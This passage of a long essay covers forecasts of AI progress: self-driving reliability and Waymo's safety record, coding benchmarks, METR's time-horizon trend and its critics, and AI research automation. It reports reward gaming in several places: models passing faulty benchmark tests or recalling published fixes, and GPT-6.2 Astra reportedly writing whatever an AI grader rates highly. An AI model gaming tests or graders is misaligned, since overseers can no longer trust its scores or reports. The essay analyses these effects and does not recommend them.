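| 100 | 100,000 miles | 1,000 miles |
| 1,000 | 10 million miles | 10,000 miles |
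| 10,000 | 1 billion miles | 100,000 miles |

At first the car fails about every 90 miles. Solving the ten most common situations that cause failures extends this to about 900 miles. The next tenfold improvement requires solving 100 situations, and the one after that requires 1,000. Engineers also have to find each situation first, and a test fleet that covers 10 million miles a year would meet each of those 1,000 only about once a year. This differs from errors adding up over a long task because each tenfold reduction in the error rate takes more work than the last.

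Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, gave a less pessimistic account in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that each "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90 to 99 percent, takes about the same amount of work. He roughly estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. He also recalled a perfect ride in one of Google's cars around 2014. Even if the work per nine stays constant, a system can perform perfectly in a demonstration many years before it is reliable enough to run without a driver.

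The invented table may exaggerate the work because it treats every situation as a separate problem. A neural network trained on many kinds of obstacle can often recognise a kind it has never seen. A car on a city street can also slow down or stop when its software is unsure, so the result is a delay instead of a possible crash.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Engineers also had to show that serious failures had become rare enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much test driving this would take. Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal failure on each mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below F, testers need enough failure-free miles to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

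(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a very small F, ln(1 − F) is about −F. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so n is about 275 million miles, more than four million times the length of the Urban Challenge course. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

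This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If a car's true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, testers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing, at the same level of confidence, that its rate is lower. That would take the same fleet more than 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far less driving. Showing that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without a reported injury.

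Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. They recommended adding simulations, tests of particular scenarios and pilot projects. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except the miles it has driven, although nobody would build one without other reasons to trust it.

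Such evidence can make a large difference. Suppose design reviews and simulations make it 90 percent likely that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and 10 percent likely that the two rates are equal. After 100 million miles without a death, the probability that the car has the lower rate rises to 96 percent. But that figure depends heavily on the initial 90 percent, which a sceptical regulator would question. Both calculations also assume that the car and the conditions stay the same, whereas companies regularly update their software and move into new cities.

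### Making the task smaller

Waymo built a working service partly by improving its software and partly by limiting where its cars drive. It maps each service area in advance, recording the expected positions of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), so one sensor can detect an obstacle that another misses. Tesla uses only cameras. According to Contrary Research, Musk considers the other sensors expensive and unnecessary, and Tesla is betting that enough data and computing power will make cameras sufficient.

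Waymo's cars can also ask people for help. A remote worker might tell a car which lane is open around an obstruction, but the car still does its own steering and braking. In early 2026 Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 such workers for more than 3,000 cars. That is far too few to drive the cars remotely, but the service still relies on human judgment in some rare cases. Some of the workers are in the Philippines, and Lee and Ball discussed on the AI policy podcast *AI Summer* whether work so important to safety should be done in the United States.

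Waymo expands into a new city in stages. It first drives with a specialist on board, then carries its own employees without one, then invited riders, and finally the public. In Dallas it carried nearly 150,000 invited riders between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone. At that point it had not begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

All this reduces the number of rare situations a car can meet, and it lets engineers find the remaining ones while the fleet is small. It also means that when a Waymo drives well in Phoenix, that is good evidence that it will keep doing so there, but weaker evidence that it would drive well in a town Waymo has never mapped.

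### Waymo's safety record

Waymo (2023) reported in February 2023 on its first million miles without a human driver. By the end of June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. Even so, that is too few miles to establish much about deaths, since human drivers at the national rate would have had only about three deaths over the same distance.

The result for injuries is much clearer. In the cities it analysed, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, or 82 percent fewer. It also had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths where human drivers would have had about 58. These figures count every such crash in which another vehicle, a person or an object made contact with a moving Waymo, whoever was at fault.

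Waymo made this comparison itself, but it published the data. To try to make the comparison fair, it used human crash rates from the same counties, gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raised the human figure to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without that last correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

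The reduction varies by city, mostly because the human rate varies. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate is 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with a careful, sober person. They also leave out freeways and contain hardly any driving in snow.

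Waymo's ridership has grown less predictably than its safety record has improved. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected that it could reach a million by early 2026. That projection matched the past growth rate, with rides doubling every five months. But Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving a little more than half a million rides a week, so the number had doubled only about once in 19 months. A taxi company needs cars, depots and permits as well as good software, so slower growth in rides doesn't show that its driving has stopped improving.

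### The freeway ban

Driverless cars came to city streets before freeways, even though freeways look easier because they have no pedestrians, crossings or traffic lights. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, five years after its first public rides on city streets. At 65 miles per hour a car has less time to react, and stopping in its lane as a precaution can cause a crash. In 2010 one reader of a blog post on self-driving cars expected drivers to steer on ordinary streets and switch on an autopilot on the freeway, which was a good forecast for cars with a person ready to take over.

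On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incident and that its cars hit nothing.

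The company then suspended its freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The California halt was the second there that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

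Second Thoughts had included both construction and police directing traffic in its list of difficult situations three years earlier. Knowing about a kind of situation in advance is evidently not enough to handle it, because every construction site has a different arrangement of cones, signs and workers. The incidents would also not appear in Waymo's injury statistics, since nobody was hurt. Those statistics are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the streets they serve, but they provide little evidence about freeways.

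### A bet from 2010

A $500 bet between two journalists set unusually clear terms for a forecast about self-driving. Ryan Avent thought that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, and Timothy Lee disagreed. *A Bet* (Lee, 2010) set the test for her sixteenth birthday, in 2026. Avent would win if a person without a driving licence could legally get into a self-driving car in Washington, DC, give it an address in Philadelphia, fall asleep and wake up there. The car could be a taxi, but it had to be commercially available and drive without human guidance, even remote guidance.

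Lee gave four reasons for expecting to win:

1. Cars still relied on a human driver in tricky situations and probably couldn't handle fog, rain or ice.
2. Turning a prototype into a product usually takes longer than people expect.
3. Courts would make manufacturers pay far more for a crash than they make an ordinary driver pay.
4. Regulators would be slow to approve the cars, since they would get the blame for any deaths.

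Lee won the bet in March 2026 because no company offered the journey, which requires driving on freeways and a service area across several states. He and Avent revisited the bet on the podcast, and the episode's description calls Lee "right for the wrong reasons". He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but practical problems and rare situations had slowed Waymo more.

That judgment seems a little harsh. Lee's first reason was about difficult situations. He told a reader that driving typical roads in normal conditions was "practically a solved problem" and that the hard part was managing failures. He also guessed that software might match human drivers sometime in the 2020s, which fits Waymo's record on city streets. He was more clearly wrong about the law. He thought policymakers would start debating only once cars had safety records comparable to people's, but California let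 Cruise charge for driverless rides in 2022, before any company had driven enough to establish such a record.

Lee also made a broader prediction outside the bet. He doubted that consumers would have self-driving cars before the 2030s. For taxis, this was too pessimistic by about ten years. By July 2026, anyone could hail a driverless Waymo in more than ten cities. Avent was wrong to expect that children born in 2010 would not need a licence, but his general optimism was more accurate than the result of the bet suggests.

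### Late or unfinished?

On one reading of this history, the forecasters were right about driverless cars but gave dates up to a decade too early. On the other, they forecast a car that could drive anywhere, which nobody has yet built.

For city taxis, the first reading is better supported. Brin's forecast came true near Phoenix three years late, and the service did not spread to many cities until the mid-2020s. Part of the method also carried over. The race cars already combined lasers, radar, cameras and maps, as Waymo's do, although deep learning later took over much of the object recognition. No threshold stopped progress. The predicted dates were too early because companies treated the demonstration as most of the work, when a car that could finish a 60-mile course still had to become thousands of times more reliable.

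The second reading is right so far for a car that can replace a human driver on any trip. The cities in Waymo's safety analysis have almost no snow. Waymo is preparing to carry passengers without a driver in Denver, which will test its software in a colder climate. Even a successful service there would cover only mapped roads in good enough weather.

A second public bet, described in Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, may settle part of the question. The programmer John Carmack bet fellow programmer Jeff Atwood $10,000, to go to charity, that passengers in major cities will be able to buy fully self-driving cars or rides in them by 1 January 2030. To count, a car must do all the driving in all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies.

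## Coding: from short programs to long software projects

A bug in a test program usually harms nobody, unlike a driving mistake, so AI developers can test a coding system thousands of times a day, much faster than Waymo can find out whether its cars handle roadworks. In 2021 language models could write single short functions, and by late 2026 they could finish software projects that take a person about a week. Success on easier tasks was followed by success on harder ones, but some forecasts of when this would happen were too early and others too late. Code that passes its tests has also often been less useful than the scores suggested.

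### From single functions to real projects

OpenAI released the benchmark HumanEval in July 2021. Each of its 164 problems describes one Python function, and a system passes if its function gives the right output on a few test inputs. GPT-3 solved none, while Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code, solved 29 percent.

SWE-bench, from October 2023, uses 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source projects. The system gets a report and the project's full code, and has to change the right files. It passes if the tests for that problem now succeed and the project's other tests still do. Anthropic's Claude 2 had scored 71 percent on HumanEval but solved only 2 percent of SWE-bench.

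One reason is that repairs take more steps. If a repair took 11 or 12 steps, each as hard as a HumanEval problem, a system that got 71 percent of the steps right would complete about 2 percent of the repairs. Claude 2 also had to write its fix in one attempt, without running the code. Later systems worked as agents that could search the files, run the tests and try again.

Some of the difficulty came from flaws in the benchmark. In August 2024 OpenAI had programmers screen the problems, and they found many with vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct solutions. GPT-4o scored 16 percent on the original benchmark and 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems that passed the screening. SWE-bench Pro, released in September 2025, requires longer changes to a wider range of projects.

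| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 29% (Codex, July 2021) | 92% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) |
| SWE-bench | 2% (Claude 2, October 2023) | 16% (GPT-4o, August 2024) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 94% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% (GPT-5, September 2025) | 78% (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

At each step, a model's high score on the easier benchmark poorly predicted its score on the next one. GPT-5 solved 75 percent of SWE-bench Verified but 23 percent of SWE-bench Pro. High scores on the easier benchmark better predicted how later models would score on the harder one. Models passed 70 percent on HumanEval in July 2023, on SWE-bench Verified about two years later, and on SWE-bench Pro about a year after that.

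The highest scores on SWE-bench Verified are hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its audit found faulty tests in roughly one problem in six. Leading models could also recall some of the published fixes from their training data. A model that scores 94 percent must be passing many of the faulty tests by guessing or remembering details that the problem description leaves out.

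### Contest problems

For a while, programming contests seemed to have a level of difficulty above which AI models failed. LiveCodeBench Pro, released in June 2025, sorts contest problems into three levels of difficulty. The best model solved 53 percent of the medium problems, but none solved any of the hard ones.

Problems in these contests have Elo-style ratings on the same scale as the contestants. The hard problems were rated above 3,000. The best model, working without tools, was rated about 2,100, which gives it a 0.6 percent chance of solving a problem rated 3,000 under the Elo formula. Steady progress along one scale would therefore predict its score of zero on the hard problems. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rating of 2,887 on the benchmark, which raises the chance of solving a problem rated 3,000 to 34 percent.

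In September 2025, three months after the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest within the five-hour limit. The best human team solved 11.

### The time-horizon trend

Each of these benchmarks covers a narrow range of difficulty and saturates within a few years, while METR's time horizon covers a much wider range. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They also found that o3 was well above the trend line, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024.

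METR's later measurements are consistent with that suggestion. The November 2026 figure comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | original 170 | 207 days |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 228, from January 2026 | 131 days |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 228, from January 2026 | 89 days |
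| November 2026 update | a new set with much longer tasks | 3.6 months (about 110 days) |

A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by 10.

Part of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. When METR introduced the larger collection in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent. The November figure is also slightly longer than the 89 days METR had found for the period since 2024. It confirms that the faster trend continued on longer tasks, but it doesn't show that progress sped up again.

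Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures: METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no other tools, and developers have probably done less reinforcement learning on such tasks. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been harder to detect.

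The systems of 2026 are still language models, as Codex was, but since 2024 developers have added much more reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. Someone who extrapolated from 2019–2024 was right to expect that systems would complete longer tasks, but could not have predicted the new rate of growth from the old trend.

### How forecasts from the trend turned out

Several forecasters put dates or numbers on this progress before they knew the result.

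| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031 | about one working week by November 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 75% in August 2025; above 85% in April 2026 |
| Cotra, January 2026 | a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November |
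| Cotra, March 2026 | a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by November |

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. AI reached the scenario's benchmark figure about eight months late. Aaron Staley pointed out the shortfall in a comment on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) after GPT-5's release. Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest curve put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview was still at about three hours in METR's May 2026 figures.

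That August, even people who expected rapid progress thought it had been slower than it could have been. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen good arguments that horizons could reach eight hours by then. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, with horizons doubling about every 135 days that year. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours.

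Cotra made the opposite mistake in January 2026, when she forecast too little progress. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The dataset she used had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

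Faisal, citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take people about a work week. If that is their 50 percent horizon, Cotra's January median was almost half too low, though the result was at the edge of her range. Her March guess of over 100 hours looks too high, unless the newest models are far ahead of those in METR's update. The faster trend alone would have predicted this well. Starting from five hours and 20 minutes in November 2025, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 54 hours a year later, while a doubling time of seven months gives 17 hours.

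A horizon of one working month is about two doublings above 40 hours. Models would reach it in mid-2027 at the recent rate, or in early 2028 at the old rate of one doubling every seven months. Both dates are before the earliest one Kwa and colleagues gave.

### Why long tasks are scarce

METR's January 2026 collection has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. People had completed only five of them under timed conditions, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

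Timing people is expensive. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR's testers earned $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. About half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded, so getting four successful times for one 40-hour task would take about eight attempts and cost up to $32,000 before bonuses. Each task also needs an automatic scorer that accepts every good solution, which is harder to write for a large project than for a small function.

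Long tasks that can't be split into shorter ones may also be rare. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them separately. Cotra argues that most months-long software projects are partly like this. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month's work on an online shop divides fairly naturally into parts such as the checkout page and the stock list. If large projects were just collections of week-long tasks, agents that could reliably do a week's work could complete projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough for workers with no view of the whole might itself take two months.

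### Why the error bars widen

A shortage of long tasks matters most when systems can do nearly all the shorter ones. Suppose a collection has 20 long tasks, each taking 16 hours, and each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by the same factor as in the earlier worked example (β = 0.5).

| Long tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 28 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 52 hours |
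| 16 of 20 | 109 hours |

Two more successes roughly double the estimate. The horizon lies beyond the tasks in the collection, so the estimate depends on how far the curve has to be extended. Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. The upper end of the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate with the original collection to 2.3 times with the January collection.

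Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. In its March analysis, METR found that 80 percent of its estimated times were probably within a factor of four of the true value. METR probably overestimated the times of the tasks listed as longest, because overestimating a task's time moves it up the list. METR calculated that correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent.

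### Critics of the trend

Witkin thinks several problems make METR's graph worthless as evidence about AI replacing skilled workers. METR recruited its human testers mostly through its employees' contacts, timed about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewarded slow work. Roughly a third of the tasks in the main collection had public solutions that models could have seen in training. In METR's original tests, no model succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin considers more realistic.

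METR did not comment on Witkin's article, but its other work addresses some of these points. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR also says it has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ greatly.

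Slow testers would not affect the doubling time if they inflated every task's time equally, but Witkin thinks the inflation is probably worse on long tasks, where a specialist's knowledge saves the most time. True progress would then be slower than it looks. METR's January figures put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in November 2025, a doubling time of about five months. If the short times are right but the long ones are four times too high, the doubling time becomes about seven months. That is a large error for anyone forecasting a date, but the growth would still be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian criticise METR's estimates in detail but do not challenge the exponential growth.

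*How to game the METR plot* objects that too few tasks decided the 2025 results. The leading models' horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, and METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of that length. A company could have improved its score noticeably by training on the skills those tasks required. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between two models released in the same month, but a weaker reason to doubt a trend that has continued through two changes of tasks.

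The most serious recent challenge uses data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the results of their own staff's research tasks. Extending the trend using Epoch's index gives an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam finds that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

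Those ratios compare the two companies' results with the best models anywhere. When Naam uses each company's own model on both sides, they fall to 33 and 41. The 26.7 hours is also converted from another index, not measured. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anyone. If more than a fifth of them are, no system could reach 80 percent. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to dismiss. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR agrees its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that models did worse on the open-ended tasks requiring judgment that METR added in its November update.

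### Passing tests and being fit to merge

The maintainers who look after an open-source project's code decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official version. They care about more than whether the change works, because other people will have to read and extend the code.

In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The code passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time, but reviewers judged none of it ready to merge. It lacked adequate tests of its own, and much of it had poor documentation or broke the projects' style rules. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to clean up a change that passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer would take to do the whole task.

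In a larger follow-up in March 2026, METR had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Because maintainers don't always agree, METR also showed them human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they approved only 68 percent of those. After correcting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives code quality and broken project conventions as the reasons.

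The approval rate also seemed to rise about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, though METR considered this result less certain. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents because they had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's objections and send a corrected version. The models were also from 2024 and 2025.

Newer models still fall short on some kinds of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's operations. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

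### Do programmers work faster with AI?

METR's randomised trial in early 2025 directly measured how AI affected developers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19 percent longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

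This is consistent with the horizons METR was measuring at the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models in the trial, had a horizon of about an hour, measured by how long tasks take people new to the code. Developers who knew the code as well as METR's maintainers knew theirs might need only 3 to 12 minutes for the same tasks. The tasks in the trial took its developers about two hours on average, so they were handing over work that the model usually could not finish, then spending time checking and correcting the result.

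METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Developers returning from the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits finished 4 percent faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the trial, when they expected AI to save them a lot of time.

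Suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks take equally long without AI, it saves 25 percent of the total time. But if the developer leaves the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, because they might have to do them without AI, the trial will show no saving.

Many developers now also run several agents at once. If a developer runs three two-hour tasks side by side, all three are done in two hours, but a trial that times each task separately records six hours. METR now considers this trial design unreliable and is testing alternatives, such as estimating time saved from records of what coding agents did.

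## AI research: tasks with and without quick feedback

Agents that can finish a week of programming can already do a large part of an AI researcher's job, because researchers spend much of their time writing and running code. But researchers also choose what to study and decide what their results mean, and tests can't check those decisions. AI companies can automate the whole job with current methods only if progress on the parts a computer can check carries over to the rest.

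### How soon success shows

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing badly written web pages from the training data would make a language model better at mathematics. They first decide whether the question is worth their time and computing power. They then design an experiment, perhaps training one small model with those pages and one without, write the code, and run it. Finally, they judge whether the result would hold for a much larger model.

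| Task | How soon success shows | How clearly it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | months or years | poorly, because a sensible choice can lead nowhere and a bad one can get lucky |
| Designing the experiment | days or weeks, when results arrive | partly, because an experiment can run perfectly without answering the question |
| Writing the code | seconds or minutes | well if there are tests, though they can miss a bug that only weakens the result |
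| Running it | minutes to days | well for crashes, less well for a training run that slowly goes wrong |
| Judging the result | weeks or months, when others build on it | poorly, because chance can produce a convincing result |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in much the same way, but counts coding as part of designing the experiment. It points out that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and neglect the choice of research ideas.

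Checking a result can take far more computation than producing it. Suppose researchers remove bad pages from a model's training data, and the new model scores one point higher on a mathematics test. Suppose also that scores vary by chance between training runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of one point. Even if removing the pages had no effect, comparing one model trained with them to one trained without them would show a gain of at least one point 24 percent of the time. Comparing the averages of 16 models of each kind reduces this to 0.2 percent, but it takes 32 training runs instead of two.

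A few research problems give quick feedback from start to finish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that trains an existing model further. METR had already chosen the question, and participants could time the script after every change. METR randomly gave each participant Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

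In a July note, METR (2026) lists AI contributions to similar problems, including contests to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR cautions that these contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report successes.

### Why reinforcement learning needs a reliable check

Reinforcement learning improves a model only through scored attempts, and it needs a great many of them. If a set of tests takes ten seconds to run, a thousand machines can score 8.6 million attempts a day. A research direction that takes six months to evaluate yields one score in that time, and the score doesn't show which of the hundreds of decisions along the way contributed to the result.

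Developers could score research proposals faster by having a person or another model grade them, but training would then also reward bad proposals that the grader approves by mistake. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is good, and the grader approves 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, the grader approves 90 good and 990 bad, so eleven in twelve rewards go to bad proposals. The model would mostly learn to write bad proposals that the grader approves. If a check approved the same share of good proposals but only one in a thousand bad ones, about 90 percent of the rewards would go to good proposals.

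Something like this may have happened to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is a reviewer's impression, and it doesn't show that training against a grader caused the behavior.

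Epoch AI notes that reasoning models' faster progress on benchmarks roughly coincided with leading companies' growing focus on reinforcement learning. But the benchmarks in Epoch's capabilities index have fixed scoring rules, so the index can't show whether the gains extended to work without such rules.

### OpenAI's record of delegated tasks

OpenAI published two reports in late 2026 on how its own research staff use agents. One of them, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company measures success. An AI agent reviews the tasks staff have given to coding agents, estimates how long each would take a person, and classifies the outcome as a success or a failure. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

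OpenAI's follow-up, published on 18 November, gave success rates for agents working without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

These rates would be much higher if OpenAI counted successes with human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, so counting them would have more than doubled the success rate.

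The kinds of task that staff delegated also changed, and this alone could produce a rise of that size. If agents always completed 60 percent of clearly described tasks and 5 percent of vague ones, increasing the share of clearly described tasks from 15 to 55 percent would raise overall success from 13 to 35 percent, even with no improvement in the agents. But the actual change may have hidden some of the agents' improvement, because OpenAI's September report found that staff were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate.

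OpenAI's figures leave out uncertain outcomes, and this matters more for the question of judgement. It is usually clear whether an agent has fixed a broken script, but much less clear whether it has chosen a promising research direction. The figures therefore probably describe mainly tasks with good feedback.

A task with quick feedback can still be hard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Engineers can test inference code automatically, so the failures presumably have more to do with how much an agent must understand and how many steps it must get right than with slow feedback.

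OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Between January and August, output grew in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. That share understates planning's importance, since a decision about what to study may take one paragraph and the code for it thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI says people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

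Staff evidently find the agents useful. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of agent computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents.

The researchers OpenAI interviewed nevertheless criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", output that looks finished but has little value. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

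The credit to Codex is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that agents can contribute ideas as well as labour. But pretraining has the clearest measure of success in AI research, which is how well a model predicts text it was not trained on. An agent good at proposing changes to pretraining may be much worse at choosing a topic for which no such measure exists.

### What Anthropic's 26 percent means

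Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found and repaired a fault in a data pipeline, tested the repair, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

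This figure and OpenAI's are fractions of different things:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Measured against | tasks that staff gave to agents | the company's AI research and development work |
| What counts | the agent succeeded and nobody stepped in | Claude did most of the task under supervision |
| Weighting | separate rates for each band of task length | each task counts in proportion to its human working time |
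| Who rates the work | an AI agent | partly Claude |

If researchers delegated a tenth of their work to agents and the agents completed all of it alone, a success rate like OpenAI's would be 100 percent and a share like Anthropic's would be 10 percent. A company can raise its success rate by delegating less work, or its share by delegating more.

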